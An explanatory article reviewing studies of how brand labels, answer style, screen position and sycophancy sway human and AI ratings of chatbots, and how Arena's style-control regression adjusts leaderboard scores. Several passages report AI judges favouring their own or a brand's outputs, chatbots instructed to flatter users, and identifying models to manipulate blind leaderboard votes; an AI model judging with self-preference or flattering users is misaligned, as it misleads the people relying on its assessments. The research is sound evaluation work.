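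The closest experiment is Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg's preregistered *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026). The researchers randomly assigned 1,502 American adults to be told that the same health advice came from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained for medicine, or ChatGPT. On a five-point scale, participants rated the advice's credibility at 3.53 for the human nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. The difference between the two AI sources could easily be due to chance, and the margins of error suggest that ChatGPT's advantage over the AI nurse was at most about 0.2 points.

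This is weak evidence against a brand effect, because participants also read that ChatGPT was a general tool that OpenAI had not built for clinical use. Landrum and colleagues suggest that its familiarity may have made up for its lack of medical training. Each person also judged only one source, so nobody had to choose between two names. Opposite reactions can also cancel out in an average. People who were more sceptical of doctors thought the AI nurse more competent, but this was not true of ChatGPT.

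Liu, Hinrichs and colleagues (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had a nationally representative sample of 403 American adults debate GPT-4o, introduced as either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI". Before the debate, people trusted the supposedly Chinese model less in the way they would trust a person, but they trusted it just as much to work properly. The label made no difference to how far the chatbot changed their minds, and statistical tests for the absence of an effect largely confirmed this. Initial suspicion may therefore fade once people have a text to judge. But the names were invented, so they indicated a nationality without a product's reputation, and people can be persuaded by an answer they would not have voted for.

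In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) randomly assigned 150 people to use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to think through someone else's dilemma, and introduced each model only as an "AI assistant". Ratings of intelligence, likeability, trust and other qualities did not differ by provider. With fifty people per model, the study could have missed small differences, and the models may have seemed more alike because all three followed the same instructions about their role. If people do find the models this similar without names, seeing the names could more easily affect which one they choose. The study can't show whether it would, because no group saw the names.

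In a classroom study, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, had 24 engineering students compare answers from GPT, Claude and Gemini to ten questions about digital circuits. The students knew which model was which and chose the pairs themselves, partly by familiarity. They preferred GPT most often, but a model that students choose for more comparisons has more chances to win. On seven of the questions no model matched the official solution, yet 68% of the students' judgments marked a wrong answer as correct. The researchers wanted the names to influence the students as they would in ordinary use, but they could not measure that influence without a blind group. The students might have been just as impressed by confident explanations from models they could not identify.

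### GPT-5 against GPT-4o

The best-known attempt to judge a model's answers apart from its reputation was an informal comparison of GPT-5 with its predecessor, GPT-4o. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that it was colder than GPT-4o, and OpenAI quickly brought the older model back. An anonymous developer then built a website that showed people unlabeled pairs of answers from the two models. VentureBeat reported that a slight majority of those who posted their results preferred GPT-5, while a substantial share preferred GPT-4o.

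The test does not establish that the complaints were about the name or the change itself. People chose whether to take the test and whether to post their results, and they may not have been the ones who had complained. The developer also told both models to give short answers without formatting, because otherwise it was "too easy to see which one is which". This made guessing harder, but it also removed some of the warmth and expansiveness that GPT-4o's admirers had missed.

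At least some of the preference for GPT-4o does not depend on its name. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters judged replies to 50 real requests for advice without being told whether each came from a person, GPT-4o or GPT-5. They rated GPT-4o slightly above GPT-5 on almost every measure. The task was narrow, and the study didn't measure how much showing either name would have changed the ratings.

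A proper test would not need to be very large. Suppose a famous name on one of two equally good answers raises that answer's share of the votes from 50% to 52%. If half the raters saw the name on the first answer and half saw it on the second, the first answer's share would differ by 4 percentage points between the groups. About 2,500 votes in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Arena already collects votes with names showing, in the mode where users pick both models. Comparing these with blind votes would not isolate the effect of the names, because people who choose to compare Claude with Gemini may ask different questions and have different tastes from people who vote on whatever pair they are given.

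### What happens when AI models are the judges

Researchers have tested the effect of company names much more thoroughly on AI judges, which developers often use in place of human raters. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write a blog post for each of ten titles. Each model then judged all thirty posts without labels, with true labels and with two sets of false labels. Posts labeled "Claude" scored higher whichever model had written them, and posts labeled "Gemini" scored lower. Claude chose its own posts as the best 46.7% of the time without labels, 60% when they were labeled "Claude" and about 18.5% when they were labeled "Gemini".

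The labels shifted choices of the best post by up to 50 percentage points but quality ratings by no more than 12. A small change in ratings can change which of three similar posts comes first, so a ranking built from choices could magnify a modest bias.

A model that favours text under its own name may be favouring itself or the brand. To separate the two, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, left out company names. Ten models rated selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, so no model's prose could reveal the source. The models were told that each selection was "your own selection" or that it came from "another language model". On a seven-point scale, ratings were about 0.4 points higher under the "own selection" label than under the other, and the real source made almost no difference. The models' own selections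 averaged 4.92 when labelled as their own and 4.50 when labelled as another model's, while other models' selections of matched quality averaged 4.91 and 4.48.

Without labels, the judges in this experiment no longer favoured their own work once Chae and colleagues had adjusted for its quality and each judge's strictness. Hiding names seems to work well for a list of story elements but works poorly for ordinary prose. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer clinical questions and then rank all eight answers to each. They compared the place a judge gave its own answer with the average place the other judges gave it, so that ranking a good answer highly did not count as bias. On 200 questions, judges ranked their own answers 1.24 places higher than the other judges did with names hidden, and 1.15 places higher with names showing. The judges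 probably responded to something in the text, such as a familiar style or a shared idea of what a good medical answer contains.

Other results depend on what the label says. The AI judges in *Label Over Logic?* hardly reacted to whether a comment was labeled as written by a human or an AI. But in a pilot for *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), one small model gave the same document lower scores when its filename credited an AI rather than a person. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models' preference for their own company's products changed when the researchers told them they were a rival model. According to the University of Zurich's *LLM judgement*, four models made 192,000 assessments of statements on controversial topics and showed bias only when given information about the source. This bias concerned nationality and authorship, and hiding the source's name can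 remove it more easily than it can remove a model's preference for its own writing style.

These results do not show that people react to company names in the same way. Saraf and colleagues suggest that the judges may have learned their biases from training data, which could include what people have written about each product, but did not test this.

### Can voters see through a blind vote?

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of Arena votes, argues that blind voting prevents people from judging a model by its reputation. That is true only if they can't work out which model wrote the answer.

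Software can often identify which model wrote a reply. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) did so with more than 95% accuracy in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, a study of organised vote manipulation. Models leave statistical patterns in their choice of words, as *InterPol* (2026) explains, and these remain when an answer never mentions a company. In Chae's study, a simple program that used only the selections of story elements, not prose, named the right model out of ten 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

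A program can compare thousands of answers at once, which a voter can't do. Nobody seems to have tested whether ordinary voters can tell one model from another, and most research tests whether they can tell AI writing from human writing. Zhu's workers also guessed which of the unlabelled texts a human had written. They were right about half the time for rewrites and persuasive paragraphs, and 57% of the time for summaries. But *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that people with a lot of experience of AI writing could reliably recognise it. Five of them remained accurate even after the researchers had an AI paraphrase the articles to disguise them.

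If the same is true of telling models apart, a first-time visitor to Arena will mostly be guessing, while a regular who has seen many model names revealed may recognise a favourite. The developer of the GPT-5 test clearly thought that formatting would reveal the models' identities. Removing it might hide them from people, though probably not from software. But voters would then be unable to judge the formatting, which is a real part of the answer.

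A guess may also influence a vote less than a printed name does. A name at the top of the page can affect how someone reads every line below it, whereas a guess forms during the reading, when the person may already have a favourite. The counselling experiment shows that a late discovery can still change a judgment, but the researchers told people the truth outright. A voter who only suspects that an answer is Claude's may give the suspicion little weight.

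Evidence is mixed on whether guessing the source affects people's preferences. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), 58.4% of participants correctly identified which of two adverts an AI had made. Their odds of preferring that advert were 0.4 times those of participants who thought a human had made it. The guess seems to have acted like a displayed label, but participants may instead have decided that an AI made the advert because they disliked it. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Porter and Machery that is consistent with this second explanation. People liked ChatGPT's poems more than real poets' work and were also more likely to think a human had written them, apparently because they took their own enjoyment as a sign of a human author.

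The expert raters in *When AI Gives Advice* often recognised the AI replies and still preferred them, so correctly guessing the source doesn't always prejudice raters the way a label can. But these raters were comparing AI with human writing, and a voter with strong feelings about one AI company might behave differently.

Voters' guesses about the source must also be right more often than wrong to favour a model on a leaderboard. Suppose voters think they recognise a popular company's answer in 20% of its battles, and the belief raises that answer's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. If they are right 70% of the time and mistake the opponent's answer for the company's the other 30%, the company's win rate rises by 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.3) × 10, or 0.8 percentage points. Near an even contest, that is between 5 and 6 Arena points. If they are right only half the time, the gains and losses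 cancel out, although individual votes still change because of who voters think wrote the answer.

Arena could measure how often voters correctly identify the models by asking a random sample of them, after the vote and before the reveal, which models they thought they had read. This would not show whether the guess caused the vote or the reverse. To test that, researchers would have to influence voters' beliefs themselves, for example by giving some voters a random and sometimes false hint about which model wrote an answer before they read it.

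## Experiments that change the style of an answer

Style is harder to isolate than the name above an answer because it is part of the text. In ordinary votes, it tends to come with other things people value, such as extra information. Features of style also overlap with each other. In *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of votes on the French site, the estimated advantage of formatting fell from 20.4% to 11.0% after controlling for length and language.

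Ordinary votes can be misleading about whether people like jargon. In a sample of preference data that developers use to train reward models, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other answer had none. But when Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, added jargon to answers and kept the rest as similar as they could, people chose the version with jargon only 20.9% of the time. Ordinary answers that use technical terms probably also show more detail or expertise, and people may have been voting for that.

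Even in an experiment like this, a preference for one style is a halo effect only if the style also changes how raters judge something else, especially whether the answer is correct.

### The same answer in two styles

Bharadwaj and colleagues needed pairs of answers that differed in a single feature. They had GPT-4o write an answer and then rewrite it to exaggerate the feature, for example by making it longer while changing nothing else. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to remove the feature. Raters compared the two rewritten versions and never saw the original, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

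The researchers tested 100 pairs for each feature. Three people judged each pair, choosing an answer or calling a tie, and wrote short justifications. The majority decided the result. The longer version won only 33.7% of the time. A version that agreed more with the user and echoed their language won about half the time. The exception was lists and other visible structure, which people favoured about as often as the study's reward models did, 89.5% of the time.

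The result for length contradicts the common belief that people reward length for its own sake. But the instructions produced padding, whereas a long answer on Arena may contain an extra example or a useful warning. The experiment shows that people dislike padding when they see a shorter version beside it, but not how they react to a long answer whose extra content they can't easily evaluate.

The raters often disagreed about individual pairs. The study's agreement score counts a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two-thirds, so three people tossing coins would average 75%. The raters scored 71.9% for length and 74.1% for flattery. The overall preference for shorter answers is still too large to be chance because it covers 89 pairs with a clear majority. The even split on flattery covers 85 such pairs, so it is consistent with a true preference of up to about ten percentage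 points in either direction.

These raters were probably more careful than most visitors to Arena. They had excellent records on the recruitment site, had passed a test for AI tasks, and had to explain each choice. The instructions told them to pay close attention to formatting, which may have strengthened their preference for lists. Nobody asked the raters how accurate the answers were, so the results for all four features show only what they liked.

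### Factual errors, short answers and bad grammar

In *Style over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) created answers with deliberate flaws and had crowd workers, experts and AI models compare them. Some answers contained factual errors, some were too short and some had grammatical mistakes. Those with factual errors received better ratings than those that were too short or ungrammatical.

Raters may penalize factual errors less than bad grammar or short answers for two reasons. They may notice the errors but consider them minor, which would be a questionable priority but not a halo effect. Or they may miss the errors, perhaps because the writing is fluent and complete. But raters who never check facts would also miss them, even if fluency had no effect, because bad grammar and a two-line answer are obvious, while spotting a wrong date takes knowledge or a search. To isolate a halo effect, researchers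 would have to put the same error in a polished answer and a clumsy one and compare how many raters catch it in each.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) used language models to produce answers that varied in how assertive they sounded, and found that assertiveness skewed how many factual errors raters reported. This is a halo effect, because the tone of an answer changed a judgment about its accuracy.

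As a remedy, Wu and Aji had raters compare answers separately on accuracy, helpfulness and language instead of giving a single overall verdict, and calculated an Elo rating for each criterion. This significantly improved the judgments made by AI models, especially on accuracy, but did not significantly improve those made by crowd workers.

The likely reason is that separate questions help only a judge who already has the relevant information. A large language model may be able to recognise a factual error but give it little weight in an overall verdict, and a question about accuracy alone makes the model use that knowledge. A crowd worker who doesn't know the date of a treaty still doesn't know it when a form asks about accuracy. They may then rely on their general impression of the answer, as Thorndike believed his officers did.

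If this explanation is right, separate ratings would work better with raters who know the subject, or who have the time and a reason to look things up. Developers who pay annotators can arrange this more easily than a public site can. A form with three questions and no fact-checking might even make the problem worse, because it would produce accuracy scores that look independent of style when they aren't.

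### Whether length helps people catch mistakes

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) reports an experiment that directly measured how accurately people judge AI answers. The answers were short, medium or long, and some were incorrect. Participants judged correct answers accurately about 71% to 81% of the time, depending on length, but incorrect answers only about 25% to 54% of the time.

Length therefore affected participants' accuracy as well as their taste, but not in the way a simple halo would. Participants judged correct answers most accurately when they were of medium length, and overall accuracy was also highest at that length. Perhaps short answers offered too little to check and long ones too much to read. If longer answers had simply seemed more trustworthy, participants would have accepted more of them whether they were right or wrong, so accuracy would have kept rising with length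 for correct answers and falling for wrong ones. The large gap in accuracy between correct and wrong answers is more worrying for leaderboards, since it suggests that people tend to accept what they read at any length.

Improving a text's wording doesn't always make raters trust it more. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) had raters compare scientific texts written by people with AI paraphrases meant to improve them. Raters tended to find the paraphrases moderately clearer and more exciting, but they were divided on trustworthiness. Some clearly favoured the human originals, while others strongly favoured the AI versions.

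If clarity had produced a general halo, most raters should have trusted the clearer text more. They didn't, perhaps partly because some were also looking for signs of AI, such as bullet lists, punctuation and repetitive vocabulary, although they weren't very good at identifying it. Readers could take polish as a sign of care or of AI use. Suspicion of AI should matter less on Arena, where every answer comes from an AI. A paraphrase also changes many features at once and can alter the meaning, so this comparison is less precise than one that adds a single feature.

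### The opening of an answer

Some researchers suspect that the first few words of an answer influence a vote too much. Lambert calls this prefix bias and lists it among the problems to watch for when collecting preference data. Termignon and colleagues also describe it as a known bias in human preferences, citing *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025).

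Kumar and colleagues tested reward models rather than people. They put phrases such as "I am a woman" or "I am a man" in front of the same answer and had a reward model choose between the two versions. An unbiased model would choose each version half the time. One model, trained on posts from a legal advice forum, chose the "I am a woman" version over the "I am a man" version about 90% of the time. Adding "I am a woman" to only the worse of two different answers lowered the model's accuracy by 18 percentage points, from about 79%.

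The human preferences in that training data came from upvotes on ordinary forum comments, not from choices between answers with these phrases added. The experiment therefore shows that a trained model can give too much weight to an answer's opening, but it did not test whether people do. They may well, because a reader who sees a direct answer in the first sentence might read the rest more generously or stop there. Researchers could test this by swapping the opening sentences of two answers, or by moving the same sentence from the beginning to the end, and asking people to rate accuracy as well as choose a winner.

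Termignon and colleagues also suggest that a model's speed could influence votes, because an answer that appears quickly may seem more fluent or reliable. They did not test this, but a site could by delaying one of the two answers at random.

### The position of an answer on the screen

Position is easier to study than style, because researchers can randomise it without changing the text. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four AI models side by side. The models had anonymous labels and random positions, so each position would be expected to receive 25% of the first-place rankings if position had no effect. The last position received 28.6%, and the other three received between 23.2% and 24.1%.

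*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a 5.1% gap between positions among human annotators comparing two answers, and suggests that the answer they see later may make a stronger impression. But in the battles that Arena inserts into ordinary chats, users favoured the answer on the left. The direction of the bias may depend on the layout, or on which answer people read last before deciding.

A position effect differs from both a halo effect and a user's taste, because the text is the same wherever it appears. The effect is small among people, but in a simulation of the PRISM-X experiment, an AI playing the users ranked the first model best in 44.9% of trials and the last model best in only 7.2%. When a site assigns positions at random, the effect gives no model a lasting advantage but, like carryover, makes models look slightly more alike.

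### Flattery and friendliness

PRISM-X also examined the style of the answers, although the researchers did not vary each trait separately. An AI scored the models' replies from 1 to 10 on four traits, and the researchers measured how well each trait predicted people's ratings of the conversation from 0 to 100. With length and the other traits held equal, each extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher. The increase was 2.3 points for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking, such as the model presenting itself as a friend. Whether the model took clear positions did not predict ratings.

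Length was strongly associated with people's first choice, before the conversations diverged: each additional 100 characters went with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. But the average opening reply was only about 260 to 360 characters long, depending on the model, so another 100 characters made it roughly a third longer and probably added some real content. The result therefore doesn't conflict with Bharadwaj's finding that people reject padding, and we can't infer from it what happens when a reply that already fills a page gets longer.

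The PRISM-X figures for sycophancy are correlations, and a more agreeable reply may also have been better in ways that the four scores missed. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, varied sycophancy deliberately. Their 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Before some of these decisions, participants talked to a chatbot that had either ordinary instructions or instructions to help them feel confident in the way they were already leaning. Of the considerations the chatbot raised, 62% supported the participant's initial view in the ordinary version and 77% in the more sycophantic version.

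People found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. After each conversation, the researchers asked participants whether they wanted a later conversation to use the same chatbot or a different one. The researchers acted on one of these choices for a random 1% of participants, so the answers could have real consequences. Participants were slightly less likely to want the more sycophantic version again, though this difference could be due to chance.

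This is evidence that people don't always prefer more flattery, but the ordinary chatbot was already agreeable, about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models the researchers tested. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to the level people like best. That could explain why their result differs from PRISM-X, where models differed little in sycophancy, and from the even split in Bharadwaj's experiment. The setting may matter too. Someone trying to earn a bonus wants useful advice, while many PRISM-X conversations were about values or emotional wellbeing, and people may have wanted support.

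In one result that resembles a halo effect, the more sycophantic chatbot made people surer of their decisions than the ordinary one did, although it seemed to reduce their errors by less on questions with a right answer. So a chatbot can make people more confident without winning their approval. But the sycophantic version also gave more one-sided arguments, so its tone may not be the cause. The confidence was also in people's own decisions rather than in the chatbot's accuracy. Conlon and Schwardmann also describe a study by Sun and Wang in which agreement without flattery increased people's trust in an AI.

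A chatbot can be warm without flattering users by endorsing their opinions. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) had 312 Americans use a chatbot to find an embassy on a fictional map. Half got a friendly, encouraging version and half a brief, direct one, and both versions gave the same route. On a scale from 19 to 133, satisfaction with the conversation averaged 101.9 for the friendly version and 95.9 for the direct one, a small to moderate difference.

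Friendliness made no significant difference to the other ratings, which covered how natural the chatbot seemed, how much it helped with the task, and whether people would rather have asked a human. Warmth apparently didn't create a halo that made the chatbot seem more helpful, even though 76% of people with the friendly version found the embassy, compared with 62% of those with the direct one. The participants never learned whether they had chosen the right building, so they couldn't notice the better result.

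The higher satisfaction therefore seems to reflect a preference for the friendly style, and perhaps also a reasonable response to better guidance. The friendly chatbot repeated directions when people seemed confused and sometimes mentioned nearby landmarks, which may have helped them more than its tone did. The null results are also uncertain, because each came from a single question and, with about 155 people in each group, the study could easily have missed an effect much smaller than the one on satisfaction. Each participant used only one version, so the experiment can't show which they would have chosen in a side-by-side comparison.

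## How style predicts votes on public leaderboards

Researchers can hold an answer's content fixed in experiments, but only for answers they have prepared. Arena has records of millions of ordinary votes. Since 2024, its operators have applied a method they call style control to these votes, to estimate how strongly style correlates with winning and to adjust each model's score for the length and formatting of its answers.

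### Adding style to the regression

The method first appeared in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* in August 2024. It starts from the ordinary Bradley–Terry regression. For each battle, the analyst writes a row of numbers, X, with one place for every model on the site. The model on the left gets 1, the model on the right gets −1, and all the others get 0. Multiplying this row by the list of strengths, β, leaves only the difference between the two models in the battle, so

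P(left wins) = σ(Xβ).

Style control adds a second row, Z, which records how the two answers differ in style, and a list of coefficients, γ, one for each feature of style:

P(left wins) = σ(Xβ + Zγ).

β now gives the models' strengths when their answers have the same style, and γ gives the change in the log-odds of winning associated with each difference in style. Arena says it uses the Bradley–Terry model partly because such terms are easy to add.

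The 2024 version had four features: length in tokens (the words and fragments of words that a model processes), and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For answers A and B, the length feature is

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

and the other three follow the same pattern. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens are nearly the same length and give −0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens give −0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. LMSYS then normalised each feature, which puts them all on a common scale and makes their coefficients comparable.

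The regression can separate style from strength because each model's style varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose model A usually writes somewhat more than model B, but twice as much on some prompts. If A wins more often on those prompts, the regression attributes the extra wins to length. If A wins equally often regardless of the length gap, the length coefficient stays near zero and A keeps its full score. Even if better models generally write more, that alone does not inflate the coefficient.

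### From answer lengths to win chances

If one answer has 600 tokens and the other has 300, the length feature is (600 − 300)/(600 + 300), or about 0.33. It has the same value whenever one answer is twice as long as the other. Dividing the feature by its standard deviation, which measures how much it typically varies between battles, converts it into standard units. If the standard deviation were also 0.33, a figure chosen for illustration, the longer answer would be ahead by one unit.

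LMSYS estimated a length coefficient of 0.249 with formatting held equal. Between two equally strong models, the one whose answer is one unit longer would therefore win 56% of the time, or σ(0.249). On Arena's scale, this advantage is 0.249 × 400 / ln 10, or about 43 points, more than the gap between the first and fifteenth text models in November 2026. An answer three times as long as its rival would be 1.5 units ahead and win 59% of the time. Returns diminish because the length feature cannot exceed 1 before scaling, so in this example even an endlessly long answer would win only 68% of the time.

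The formatting coefficients were much smaller, and they depended on whether length was also in the regression.

| Feature | All four features | Formatting only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 |

Formatted answers tend to be longer, so when length is left out, the formatting coefficients include part of its effect. The length coefficient changes much less when the formatting terms are left out, rising from 0.249 to 0.267. An answer one unit ahead on each of lists, headings and bold text gains only 0.074 in total, less than a third of the gain from one unit of length.

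### Which models moved in 2024

LMSYS introduced style control in response to users who wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high and Claude so low. It changed the rankings in the direction these users expected. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. LMSYS also lists Llama-3.1-405B among the models that rose substantially, but it stayed 6th overall and rose from 4th to 3rd on hard prompts.

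Controlling for formatting changed some models' ranks more than one would expect from its small coefficients. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, while controlling for formatting alone moved it to 8th. The correction to a model's score depends on both the coefficient and how much the model's style differs from its opponents', so a model that uses little formatting can gain a lot even when the coefficient is modest.

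A model's style-controlled rank depends on which style features are controlled for, and that choice can even determine whether the model moves up or down. The May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 10th to 8th when LMSYS controlled for length, fell to 13th when it controlled for formatting, and stayed 10th when it controlled for both.

### Emojis and tone

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and tone to that list. A Gemini model sorted the tone of each chatbot's replies into five categories, from very negative (such as sarcastic or angry) to very positive (extremely enthusiastic). With all the features in the regression, the length coefficient was 0.238, close to the 2024 figure, and formatting again mattered little.

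The emoji coefficient was −0.004, which is practically zero. It was −0.005 when the researchers dropped length and formatting and kept only emojis and tone. Tone had a clearer association with votes.

| Tone | Coefficient, all features | Coefficient, emojis and tone only | Win rate against a neutral answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 | 64% |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 | 59% |
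| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 | – |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 | 36% |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 | 54% |

Tone appears to matter far more in the win rates than in the coefficients. The very positive and neutral coefficients differ by about 0.054. If the features simply mark whether an answer has a given tone, that difference would raise the chance of winning an even match from 50% to about 51%, not 64%. The win rates are probably higher because they don't adjust for which models wrote the answers or how long the answers were. Chen and colleagues note that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones. If the newer models were also better, cheerful answers would win more often even if voters did not care about cheerfulness.

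Very negative answers did surprisingly well, beating merely negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this reflects prompts such as "Roast me", where a chatbot that joins in does better than one that deflects. In those battles the user asked for the tone, so a regression that controls for it as style also removes part of the effect of the answer's content.

After this adjustment, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

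LMArena examined data up to July 2025 and found that the style coefficients were fairly stable over time. Either a lasting bias towards long answers or a lasting tendency for long answers to contain more of what people need could explain this stability.

Arena still publishes style-controlled rankings. The leaderboard history it released in April 2026 includes text, vision, search and document rankings, each with and without style control. Outsiders can check the calculation. The 140,000 votes that LMArena released in 2025 include token and formatting counts, and in December 2025 LMArena published its ranking code as *Arena-Rank*, with a worked example of style control.

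An adjustment for style that suits one kind of task may not suit another. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes in ordinary chat. It made the unadjusted ranking the default for search while it studied the difference.

### Loading time on SEAL Showdown

Scale AI, which supplies human feedback to AI developers, launched a rival leaderboard called SEAL Showdown in 2025. People use its chat application as usual, and it occasionally offers them a comparison between the model they have been using and another, with both names hidden. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a regression with terms for length, formatting, loading time and whether a model was the one already in use.

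Before adjusting for style, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Two thousand tokens is well over a thousand words, so many of the shorter answers may have left out something useful. When Scale AI adjusted for all its style terms, Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models, fell from first place to fourth, and GPT-5 Chat moved into first.

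Users also tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load, the opposite of what Termignon and colleagues expected on the French site. Scale AI suggests that people unconsciously take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought, which would be a halo effect, but accepts that factors missing from the regression could explain the pattern.

One such factor is the reasoning some models do before they reply, which takes time and may improve the answer. Scale AI compared versions of Claude with and without extended thinking and found that the thinking versions won more often on difficult prompts, but not on easier ones. Users may therefore have preferred slow answers because they were better, at least on difficult prompts. Controlling only for loading time dropped the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd to 7th. If the model had won some of its votes because extra thinking improved its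 answers, the adjustment penalised it for a real improvement.

The adjustment seems easier to defend for o3, an OpenAI model, because the plain layout of its answers partly reflects how the test was set up. When Scale AI connected to o3 through OpenAI's API, the answers often arrived without formatting, and Scale AI showed them to users as they were. Controlling only for formatting raised o3 from 9th to 5th.

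The French government's site has published a ranking since November 2025. The ranking applies the Bradley–Terry model to votes on whole conversations and reactions to individual messages. Termignon and colleagues describe no adjustment for style. They warn that long, confident or chatty answers may win even when their information is no better, and that this is hard to separate from what users really prefer. They present the ranking as exploratory and educational, and release the data so that others can study the biases.

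### Why the coefficient cannot show the cause

All these regressions measure what goes with winning. Let s be the effect of length on voters when the content stays the same, and let c be the value to voters of the extra content that usually comes with one more unit of length. The regression has no measure of content, so its length coefficient is roughly the sum:

γ ≈ s + c.

The 2024 coefficient of 0.249 could mean that voters are swayed by length alone (s = 0.249, c = 0) or only by the extra content (s = 0, c = 0.249). They could even dislike length but put up with it for the content (s = −0.1, c = 0.349). The votes fit all three explanations equally well. The third is plausible because when Bharadwaj and colleagues padded answers without adding content, the longer version won only about a third of the time.

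The explanations have different consequences for the ranking. If a model adds a worked example to each answer, making it one unit longer than its rivals' answers, style control takes away about 43 points. That deduction is right if the extra length merely impressed voters, but not if the example helped them. LMSYS acknowledges that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. Refusals also complicate the estimate, because they are short and often deserve to lose, and each such loss makes length look more persuasive than it is.

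The adjustment can also remove too little, because its features do not include fluency or an air of expertise. Any votes these qualities win stay in the model's score. A style-controlled score can therefore be too low for a model that writes long, substantive answers and too high for one that writes concise but empty ones.

Andy Liu (2026) tried to separate style from quality by comparing models of similar strength. Using 98,000 votes from LMArena's 2025 release, Liu predicted winners from eleven text features, such as word count, bold text and hedging, without using the models' names or the meaning of the answers. Given one winning and one losing case at random, the predictions ranked the winner higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For models with overall win rates within five percentage points of each other, the figure fell to 58.5%, and the coefficient for word count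 fell from 0.58 to 0.14.

The drop suggests that much of the raw association between length and winning comes from stronger models writing more. Arena's regression already accounts for this by including each model's strength. The remaining association is too weak to support Liu's bolder conclusion that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched. Predictions that are right 58.5% of the time leave most of the outcome unexplained, and two models with equal records can still give answers of very different quality to the same prompt. Liu also notes that in close battles, style predicted the winner better than the models' identities did, since predictions from identity were right only 53% of the time. But identity could have predicted little in these battles, because Liu had selected them for having two models that won about equally often.

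LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. It could show some voters on a live site an answer with its usual formatting and others the same answer in plain text. This would measure how layout affects votes when ordinary users ask their own questions.

### Is Arena rewarding the wrong answers?

Arena maintains that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", because a chatbot has to communicate well with people. It worries mainly that an attractive answer may hide errors. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation, argues that this does happen. It says Arena's voters skim for two seconds and pick whatever looks impressive, and that the easiest ways to climb the leaderboard are long answers, heavy formatting and emojis. Its staff checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

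The 52% disagreement rate is hard to interpret because Surge AI does not explain how it chose the votes, who judged them, or whether the judges knew how the user had voted. It also does not say how it counted ties, which greatly affects what 52% means. If voters could only choose left or right, two people choosing at random would disagree half the time, so 52% would mean that the votes had almost no connection with Surge AI's own judgments. With four equally likely choices (left, right, tie and both bad), random voters would disagree 75% of the time, and 52% would indicate considerable agreement. Disagreement about a poem or personal advice may also just be a difference in taste.

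Surge AI's two examples are more convincing because the winning answer in each was wrong. One misplaced a line that Dorothy speaks in *The Wizard of Oz*. The other stated that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, although the rectangular pan has nearly twice the area (117 square inches, compared with about 64). These votes are consistent with the experiment in which people often accepted incorrect AI answers at every length.

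Surge AI blames the cake-pan vote on the answer's more confident look, but it gives no evidence of why the user chose it. A user who didn't know pan sizes or do the calculation could have picked either answer. Arena's own data also contradict part of the complaint. In the 2025 regression, emojis had almost no association with winning, and headings, lists and bold text had little once length was held equal. The result for length fits the complaint better, although longer answers may also differ in content. Surge AI gives no measurements of reading time to support its two-second figure.

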